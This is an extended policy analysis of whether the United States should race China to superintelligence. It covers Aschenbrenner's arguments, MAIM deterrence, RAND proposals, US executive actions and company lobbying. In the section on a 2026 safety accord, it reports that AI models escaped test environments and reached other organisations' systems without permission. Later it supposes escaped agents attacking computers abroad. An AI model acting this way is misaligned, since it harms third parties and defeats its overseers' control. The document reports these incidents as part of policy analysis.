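Aschenbrenner thought computing power was the most important bottleneck, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and adding researchers doesn't add chips. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics study machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading companies, apparently because they have too few chips. Aschenbrenner replied that most of those academics had worked on the wrong problems and lacked the companies' accumulated knowledge. He also argued that automated researchers would need fewer experiments, because they could check every line of code beforehand and learn to predict results.

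Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner answered it with what he called "napkin math". Over four years, algorithms had improved about 100-fold while a leading company's research staff had grown perhaps 10-fold. If a 100-fold improvement lets a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next 100-fold improvement requires only 10 times as many, progress keeps accelerating. If it requires more than 100 times as many, progress slows again, though he expected a large one-time gain even then. The argument depends heavily on his figure for staff growth, which is a guess.

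In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner applies the same reasoning to weapons. Superintelligent systems would design them and robot factories would produce them in huge numbers, so a century of military progress might take less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then decide a war. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough, for example if the leading side could shut down its enemy's forces by hacking them. He believes that even nuclear weapons would not protect the side that was behind.

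Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. In *Lock Down the Labs* he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and said a spy could learn them by going to parties in San Francisco. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later study of how to secure a national programme, says China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Algorithms are especially hard to protect. As RAND explains, a company can keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on secured servers, but its employees carry the algorithms in their heads and can give them away in conversation.

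Aschenbrenner wants a state project mainly because of the danger of theft. In *The Project* he argues that only a government can vet and monitor the researchers strictly enough and defend the data centres against attack. He also doesn't think a chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He adds that a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety, while competing companies would find it hard to agree to do this.

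He did not necessarily expect nationalisation, because the companies might "voluntarily" merge their efforts in a joint venture, with much the same relationship to the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for limits on the technology.

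A reply titled *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that the Manhattan Project is a poor guide, because keeping most military technologies secret would require a government to control a whole industrial base. It considers which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. It rules out the software that helps a model work through long tasks, since a few engineers can write it in months. Advanced chips are far harder to copy, but the government can withhold them through export controls without taking over any AI company.

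### What the Gulf War comparison supports

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how large a military advantage a technological lead can give. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this outcome to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, stealth, sensors and tank sights.

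The war is good evidence that a lead of 20 to 30 years can be overwhelming, even when the weapons are not very exotic. But it can't show that a short lead in AI would have the same effect. Aschenbrenner bases that claim on his forecast of a century's progress in a decade. If military technology advances by ten years every year, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30, but a one-year lead is worth only ten, and a two-month lead less than two. If progress is five times faster than normal instead of ten, even a three-year lead is worth only 15 years.

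Those figures also measure inventions, whereas the coalition won with weapons it already had in large numbers and crews who knew how to use them. It had more than five months to move its forces into place, and then bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground attack. A country with a new aircraft design still has to test it, manufacture it and train people to fly and maintain it. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do most of this work eventually, but he concedes that developing them might take a few extra years. That is as long as the lead, so the rival might have the same design by the time the first country had built the aircraft. The argument is stronger for cyberattacks, since an attacker can use new software almost at once.

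Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could destroy its army without risking a nuclear strike on Washington or London. A war with China would carry that risk. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on his further claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, and the Gulf War is no evidence for that.

### The forecasts in late 2026

In his more cautious timetable, Aschenbrenner expected AI to do much of an engineer's job in 2026 or 2027, though with blind spots, and to make research 1.5 to 2 times faster. In 2027 or 2028, it would automate more than 90% of the work and make research three times faster. Research would become ten times faster in 2028 or 2029, leading to superintelligence.

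The start of this timetable looks about right, given the acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026. Some early objections now look weaker. A sceptical reply in Lawfare denied that models were as capable as high school students, partly because they could not do accurate arithmetic with long numbers. That weakness has since disappeared. But people still direct the research, and the military argument depends on the tenfold acceleration, which Aschenbrenner did not expect before 2028.

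He was also right about the scale of investment, though private investors reached it without a state project. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American GDP, or about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out that this is roughly what investors had committed to Stargate, a private venture to build data centres for OpenAI. If a government takes over AI development now, it will need a reason other than funding, such as secrecy or control.

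*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of Aschenbrenner's essay, finds it more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner expected the government to tighten control of the technology as its importance became clear, but Washington loosened export controls and companies made commercial deals abroad. The review also argues that research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems has weakened the case for his optimism about safety. As of December 2026, the leading companies are still private and competing. During a contract dispute that year, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he could use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to direct private industry. Aschenbrenner expected the Project to begin by 2028, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

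### The recommendation to Congress

A state project got its most official endorsement on 19 November 2024, in the annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The top recommendation of 32 was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" general AI. The commission defined general AI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (quoted in MeriTalk). The Manhattan Project was the secret crash project that built the first nuclear bomb (The Washington Times, 2024).

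According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission proposed giving leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding rather than building a secret laboratory. It also asked the Pentagon to treat the project as a national priority, but it set no budget.

The report offered little evidence for a step as large as a programme to acquire general AI. The Decoder quotes it as saying that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. That judgement covered important new technologies in general and did not establish whether China was trying to build general AI at all. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid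 technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This has happened before, but a country can invent a technology first without being the first to exploit it. Such a programme would help with the invention, but the country would still have to put general AI to use.

Congress does not appear to have acted on the recommendation, but researchers have continued to plan for a state project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses a scenario in which the government takes direct control of development, and proposes seven safety features for such a project.

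### Whether a race would defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* a few weeks after the commission's report. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first country to build it, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They think a race requires both assumptions, and then ask how Chinese or Russian leaders would respond to an American project if those leaders believed the same things.

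Those leaders would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could still retaliate after being attacked. In a joint statement in 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither side would be tempted to launch one. A superintelligence that could find and disable those weapons would remove this protection. The threatened country could try to stop the project without starting an all-out war. It could attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would not risk its cities by escalating.

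Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious danger of war:

- Its rivals don't realise what superintelligence would mean. But the case for racing assumes that they do.
- It keeps the project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so many chips and so much electricity.
- Its rivals think they can win. But they will only think so if the race is close, and then the United States may lose.

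Aschenbrenner agrees that the danger is real, writing that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least initially. He wanted to offer China a deal once an American victory was certain, partly to avoid a last attempt at sabotage. But by then China would have had good reason to attack for some time, and it would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country it could no longer resist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would worsen existing tensions and make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

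Even if the United States avoids a war, it has to keep control of what it builds. Katzke and Futerman, like Tegmark, expect a race to make this harder. Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would. He wrote that a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let it stop for six months at a critical point. His answer therefore depends on a long lead, and a project that starts while American secrets are leaking may never have one.

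The remaining danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that the project succeeds and gives the people who command it enough power to end democracy at home. Those people would have built superintelligence quickly and in secret, without any public say. The same fear leads Aschenbrenner to favor a state project. He argues that the head of a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, while courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries. He notes that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the original Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

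Confirmation hearings would help, but several of the checks Aschenbrenner relies on require people who can refuse to obey. He warns elsewhere in the essay that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers would never have to fear a coup, and the same would be true of an American president who had them.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments should agree not to build superintelligence and verify that nobody is cheating. They expect this to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy. That is harder to believe in 2026, when the companies closest to automating AI research also sell their models to the public. An inspector who found a large data centre would still have to work out what its owner was using it for.

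Aschenbrenner thinks such a treaty would fail because a country could gain too much by cheating. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more would have gained very little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country would gain a decisive advantage by cheating for only a few months. Under Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, therefore, both countries have a strong reason to want a treaty, but relying on one is dangerous unless inspectors can find a secret project very early.

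### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to interfere with an attempt to dominate them, but they think the threat of interference could keep the peace. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt had chaired the national commission that wanted the United States to win the AI competition, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

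"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rush to superintelligence threatens every other country. If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to impose its will on its rivals. Those rivals will therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and no country will dare to attempt it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. The sabotage could range from a covert operation that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre.

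Governments have considered preventive attacks before. In the early 1960s the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme, but it did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The example shows that leaders take such threats seriously but may still accept a rival's new weapon.

The rest of the strategy would be useful even if MAIM failed, and it doesn't require the United States to build general AI first. Under nonproliferation, governments would track advanced chips, and companies would guard their model weights and block malicious uses, which would make it harder for terrorists and rogue states to get dangerous AI. Under competitiveness, the United States would manufacture more of its own chips to depend less on Taiwan, and would adopt AI in its armed forces.

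The most detailed criticism of MAIM came from RAND. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined it soon after publication in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later summarised their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Even with good intelligence, it would have no obvious threshold at which to attack. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* similarly argues that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight. Mazarr also doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and thinks the threat might encourage a country to rush to finish before anyone could stop it.

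Mazarr's most serious objection is about escalation. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that knows it could retaliate after an attack doesn't have to strike at the first sign of trouble. Under MAIM, a country has to act on ambiguous evidence before the other side has done anything. Mazarr and his colleagues feared this would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and colleagues predict sabotage, and they also recommend intelligence operations and "targeted disruption" to detect and deter destabilising AI projects. To reduce the risk of misjudgement, they want governments to make data centres more transparent, agree on clear escalation steps and put AI infrastructure far from cities. They admit that defining thresholds and watching rival projects are "wicked problems", which need constant adaptation and have no purely technical solution. Mazarr's point about hundreds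 of targets applies mainly to missile strikes, but the sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind also includes covert cyberattacks, which might delay a project without destroying its buildings.

Some leaders would probably consider sabotage whatever strategists recommended, and RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in a simple game between the United States and China. But even if sabotage is likely, the threat of it may not be a good deterrent. A country can only be deterred by a threat it knows about, and if a covert attack looks like an engineering fault, its victim will repair the damage and carry on. An open attack is a much clearer warning, but it is also much more likely to start a war.

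AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Lifland and other members of the AI Futures Project, uses a similar threat to support an agreement. In the scenario, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Because the threat enforces rules that every country has accepted, governments don't have to guess where the threshold is, though they still have to detect violations.

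### Getting through the transition without winning it

Mazarr doubts that there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and thinks many of its advantages will take years to become useful. He therefore proposes that the United States and China improve their intelligence about AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, prepare their societies for accidents and attacks, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

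*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) proposes a related strategy, in which the United States would prepare to get through the transition to general AI whoever arrived first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is inspired by the Cold War, when missiles that could survive a first strike made such a strike pointless. If China could not cripple American AI or use its own to win a quick military victory, it would have less reason to try, and the United States would have less reason to panic about being second.

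*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous assessment published online two days later, describes the paper's case against a sprint to general AI. A sprint works only if the United States builds it first, gains the advantages quickly and keeps them, while its rivals refrain from preventive attacks and society copes with the disruption. Each condition is plausible, but relying on all of them is risky. If there were five independent conditions, each 80% likely, the chance of meeting them all would be about one in three.

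According to the same assessment, Frelinger and Mueller want to harden and disperse AI infrastructure, build in spare capacity and protect key personnel. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would develop countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for weapons that would require them. The government could harden and disperse data centres without general AI. It might need very capable models to design countermeasures quickly, but only in time to meet each threat, not necessarily before China had such models.

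The assessment praises the paper's caution but finds several weaknesses. One objection is that the paper criticises MAIM for assuming that states can detect a rival's approach to general AI, but then relies on a new intelligence centre to detect dangerous applications. These are different tasks, however. A new drone or missile usually has to go through tests and production that spies and satellites can observe, although new cyberweapons would be much harder to spot in advance. A more capable model may look the same from outside as the last one. Mistakes are also less dangerous under Rideout, because a false alarm from the intelligence centre leads the government to waste money on a countermeasure, whereas a false alarm under MAIM could start a war.

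The most important objection is that recursive self-improvement could give one country a lead that the others never close. The Cold War is no guide here, because nuclear arsenals do not improve themselves. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months' lead can be decisive, a country that survives the transition may still be powerless afterward. Based on his own argument about weapons, this seems less likely where the leader has to build physical things, and more likely in cyberspace. Resilience at least gives a country some time in both cases.

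The assessment also warns that China could misread hardened data centres as a sign that the United States was about to bid for dominance. MAIM would add to that suspicion, because it depends on each side being able to sabotage the other's projects, and the protection Frelinger and Mueller want would make American projects harder to sabotage. The United States can't easily follow both strategies. It could try to reassure China by promising not to attack Chinese projects, as Mazarr suggests, but China would have to believe the promise.

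Rideout's cost is unclear. The proposal calls it relatively cheap, but the assessment doubts this because dispersing data centres and duplicating equipment could make American AI less efficient during a close competition. But the plan's benefits may offset some of its cost. RAND argues elsewhere that if AI accidents become more common, companies and countries that handle them well will have an advantage.

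A government's preference among these strategies will depend partly on what it expects from a lead. In exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress. The participants also wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether a rival's breakthrough would give it a lasting advantage. In September 2026 RAND published a broader strategy, "Freedom of Action", which is meant to avoid settling that question too early. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), the strategy calls for the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, including on tools to verify possible agreements and plans for responding to crises.

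## United States policy and what AI companies asked of it

Since October 2024, Presidents Biden and Trump have both told the federal government that American security depends on leading the world in AI. But neither adopted the commission's recommendation to race for general AI in his main policy documents. Those documents contain a few goals that would matter in such a race, and many more about chips, energy, exports and AI adoption. AI companies also argued that American security depends on AI leadership when they asked for help with all of these and for relief from regulation.

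### Leadership in the Biden memorandum

The Biden administration issued its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in the same month that Amodei described the entente strategy. The memorandum has three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security, and to build an international framework for governing it. None of these requires general AI. Biden's officials expected AI to become more general and thought that one multi-purpose system might do the work of many separate tools agencies were using, but an agency can act on that prediction by buying a general-purpose model already on sale.

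Several of Biden's instructions would still help an American company to build general AI first. He wanted the United States to keep developing the most advanced AI chips and building the most powerful data centres, with faster permits for the centres and their clean power. He made it a national security priority to admit skilled AI researchers from abroad. He also told intelligence officials to get better at identifying foreign threats to the industry, including espionage. The same chips, power and researchers would also help a company selling translation software, so these measures make sense whether or not general AI is close.

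The officials gave two main reasons for wanting a lead. Competitors might soon spend more on AI research than American companies could without government support, and a country that is ahead is less likely to be surprised. According to the memorandum, voluntary testing of new models before release was also essential to preserving American leadership. The Commerce Department would run the tests to see whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and whether they posed risks by acting autonomously.

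### Dominance in the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office and published his own strategy six months later. In that strategy, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), he called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's opening lines, which Asia Times quotes, define winning as having the largest AI "ecosystem", though "dominance" sounds like a decisive strategic advantage. The country with the largest ecosystem, according to the plan, will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, similarly said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer. The stack includes everything from chips to finished applications.

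A country could have the largest ecosystem without the most capable model, and could later lose that lead. The administration nevertheless compared the contest to the space race, a comparison the national commission on AI had rejected in 2021.

Some parts of the plan do bear on general AI. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI policy, states that the country "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". The administration wanted the United States to remain the leader in any breakthrough as important as large language models. It asked intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects, and it proposed research on how to understand and control AI systems. It conceded that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, but it treated this as an obstacle to using AI in defence rather than a reason to build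 more slowly.

Much of the plan concerns other things, including AI adoption, scientific data, drone supply chains, retraining workers, data centres and chip factories. The administration thought slow adoption, especially in large organisations, held the country back more than a shortage of good models, so it told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare their own use of AI regularly with that of rivals. On the day the plan appeared, Trump also signed an order on selling American AI abroad. The order's text is in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*.

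The difference between the two prizes matters most for exports. Selling China advanced chips is dangerous if general AI is near and will give its first owner lasting dominance, but if the prize is market share, each sale is a small gain. Transformer reports that Trump's officials disagree about how near general AI is, and that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His remark now looks mistaken, given how much of the leading companies' research AI was doing by the autumn of 2026, but it helps to explain why the administration loosened controls that Biden had tightened.

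### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. It looked more like a Manhattan Project, a comparison the order itself makes. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the Department of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines computing resources such as the supercomputers at its national laboratories. Scientists would use it to train models for particular fields and to run AI agents that test hypotheses. The department had 120 days to catalogue suitable data, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. The administration expected the security benefits to come from advanced materials, semiconductors, quantum technology and energy.

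None of this requires a programme to acquire general AI. The administration is betting that current or upcoming models can speed up the research behind new defences. If it is right, it will be harder to argue that those defences cannot be developed without general AI. The mission could also help somebody build general AI, since large computers and well-organised data are useful for training almost any model, but the order gives the platform a different purpose.

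### A race for "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites and reports. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now says that the country is "in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. Anyone who knows the term from Bostrom or Aschenbrenner could easily read this as a promise to build a system far more capable than any human.

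The order contains no such promise. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an analysis by a Washington law firm, explains that SI includes whatever federal law already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. According to the website, whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards, which is the Action Plan's argument with "AI" changed to "SI". The website also applies the new name to the 2025 export order.

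Trump had tried out the name a week earlier at the United Nations, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the change as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development.

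The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition to Congress. If Congress chose a narrower one, "the race for Super Intelligence" could come to mean a race for superintelligence in the usual sense. For now, the use of the term in a federal document gives almost no indication of whether the government wants to build such a system.

### What the companies asked for

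In July 2024 Sam Altman argued in The Washington Post that either the United States and its allies would shape AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to increase their own power. He warned that the American lead was far from guaranteed. He asked for better protection of AI companies' secrets and data centres, a large expansion of computing capacity and electricity supply, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions to set norms for AI. Amodei described much the same coalition three months later, but Altman said less about military superiority and more about infrastructure, which OpenAI needed regardless of the security argument.

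OpenAI made more specific requests in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its Action Plan. The company wanted the federal government to protect AI developers from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with federal officials. It also asked the government to preserve companies' right under fair use to train models on copyrighted material without permission. OpenAI argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use all the data they wanted and American ones could not. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in support of every proposal.

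The copyright argument has some merit, because a company that had to negotiate with millions of rights holders, or fight them in court for years, would lose time to a competitor that did neither. But Congress could let companies train on the material without much delay and still charge them a standard fee for it. OpenAI could also fairly complain that fifty sets of state rules are harder to follow than one. A single federal law would solve that problem, and it could be as strict as any state's.

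Google appealed to democratic leadership to explain a change in its own AI principles. In February 2025 it removed a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. This may justify working with democratic armed forces, but it does not explain why a company that does so should give up all its fixed limits. Google could have kept a narrower list of weapons it would not help to build.

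Other campaigns directly targeted regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and the governor later vetoed it. Transformer also describes television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 from a Meta-funded group whose chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

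All these companies stood to gain from what they asked for. Fair use would spare OpenAI from paying for much of its training data, and more power stations would help it run more chips. Google's old pledge had kept it out of part of the military market. A company can profit from a policy and still be right about it, but its interest is a reason to check its claims, especially those that depend on something only the company knows, such as how capable its unreleased models are.

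The companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese laboratories, wants tighter controls. Each company takes the position that suits its business and says its position will keep the United States ahead. Knowing who profits therefore can't settle the dispute. It would be more useful to know how much American chips speed up Chinese AI, and how much selling them slows the growth of China's own chip industry.

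### The autumn of 2026

After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

Trump preferred to leave safety to the companies. On 29 September, the day he renamed the technology, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei and Musk signed, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text fills one page, with the signatures on a second. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign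 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
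4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The rule about breaking into computer systems responds to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and reached other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had reported similar failures.

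The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that ignores its outside auditor mainly risks embarrassment. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The outside audit resembles what Amodei had proposed, but the accord sets no limit on the pace of progress and does not mention coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law.

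Trump took a similar approach to China. When Xi Jinping visited in September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If an American company's agents escaped and began attacking computers in China, for example, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident before Beijing treated it as an act of war. Such a warning is especially useful if each government already suspects the other of planning to sabotage its data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and remained rivals for almost three decades afterwards.

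The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that Trump had turned down wider cooperation despite progress at the summit. Kratsios had given the UN Security Council a reason the week before, arguing that new international structures for governing AI could constrain innovation. Earlier in the year, Transformer reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had written more bluntly that the real danger to AI safety was that another country might set the world's standards.

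### Security as an argument against regulation

The administration argues against regulation on the grounds that private companies, not the government, will keep the United States ahead, so anything that slows them down weakens the country. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*). The Action Plan similarly described AI as too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at such an early stage. It proposed limiting federal AI funds for states with burdensome rules, but said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not restrict innovation too much.

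In December 2025 Trump moved against state AI laws more directly, with an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by saying that leadership in AI will promote national security and American "dominance across many domains". The administration argued that companies could not compete with foreign adversaries while following different rules in each of 50 states, and that this burden fell hardest on start-ups. It wanted Congress to pass a single national standard but leave some matters, such as protecting children, to the states.

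This is a reasonable argument for uniform rules, but it covers much more than the contest with China. The order criticises, for example, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in decisions about things like jobs and loans. Even if such a law is badly written and expensive to follow, it would have very little effect on which country first built general AI, or even on which had the better military AI.

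The administration has accepted some oversight where it saw a direct threat to security. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, asking companies to give the government access to advanced models before release. The requested access period is a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order's stated aims include hardening computer systems against attack and "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026).

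The shorter period makes some sense if the American lead is only several months, as Anthropic estimated that May, because 90 days would be a large part of that lead. But early access affects when a company releases a model, and the company can usually keep using it before then, including to build the next one, so two more months of government access might have reduced its sales without slowing its progress much. The extra delay would also have harmed security if it kept a useful model from the people who defend hospitals or power grids.

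Biden and Trump both held that the United States must lead, but Biden's officials concluded that the government should build its capacity to test models, while Trump's concluded that it should remove rules. To choose between these approaches, a government would have to estimate how long a particular rule would delay releases and what it would prevent. A requirement that delays a release by two weeks and stops a model from attacking other people's computers could easily make the country safer. A licensing system that held up every new model for a year would be much harder to justify if a rival was close behind.

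Regulation might even help if the goal is to build the largest ecosystem, because foreign governments and companies have to trust American AI before they will depend on it. Huang made part of this point when he signed the accord, saying that "safety is how trust is earned". He was defending voluntary measures, but a foreign buyer may trust a legally required audit more than one the seller has promised to arrange.

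The administration has a stronger argument when it asks what China would do. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks complained that Biden's order had restrained American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". That is a fair question about any rule that causes real delay. One way to answer it would be to negotiate limits that bind both countries, but judging by September's summit, Trump was prepared to agree to little more than a hotline.

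## Whether China is racing toward general AI

*US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Supporters of racing have to show, more specifically, that somebody in China is trying to build general AI and could do it first. The Chinese government and Chinese AI companies have stated different goals, and neither has nearly as many advanced chips as American companies do.

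### The government's goals

China's main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to improve these sectors, not to achieve general AI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). The government is especially keen on robots because Chinese factories already make many of the batteries and sensors that go into them. Robotics is a priority in the latest five-year plan and for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

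Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gives a similar account in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), a collection of interviews. He says China's leaders now care about AI far more than any other technology, but don't share the American habit of asking after every advance whether general AI is close.

China's leaders still want good models. In July 2026 China's economic planning agency cited trillion-parameter models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as evidence of faster innovation, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The agency also promised to speed up work on an AI law, and repeated the promise on 3 November. China still has no national law devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The plan covers data, computing power, algorithms and safety standards from development to deployment, but has no timetable yet, according to AiSeek's *China prepares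 AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). China's plans make it less certain that regulation in the United States would let China pull ahead, as American companies often argue. But until Beijing publishes the rules, nobody can tell whether they would slow China's leading companies.

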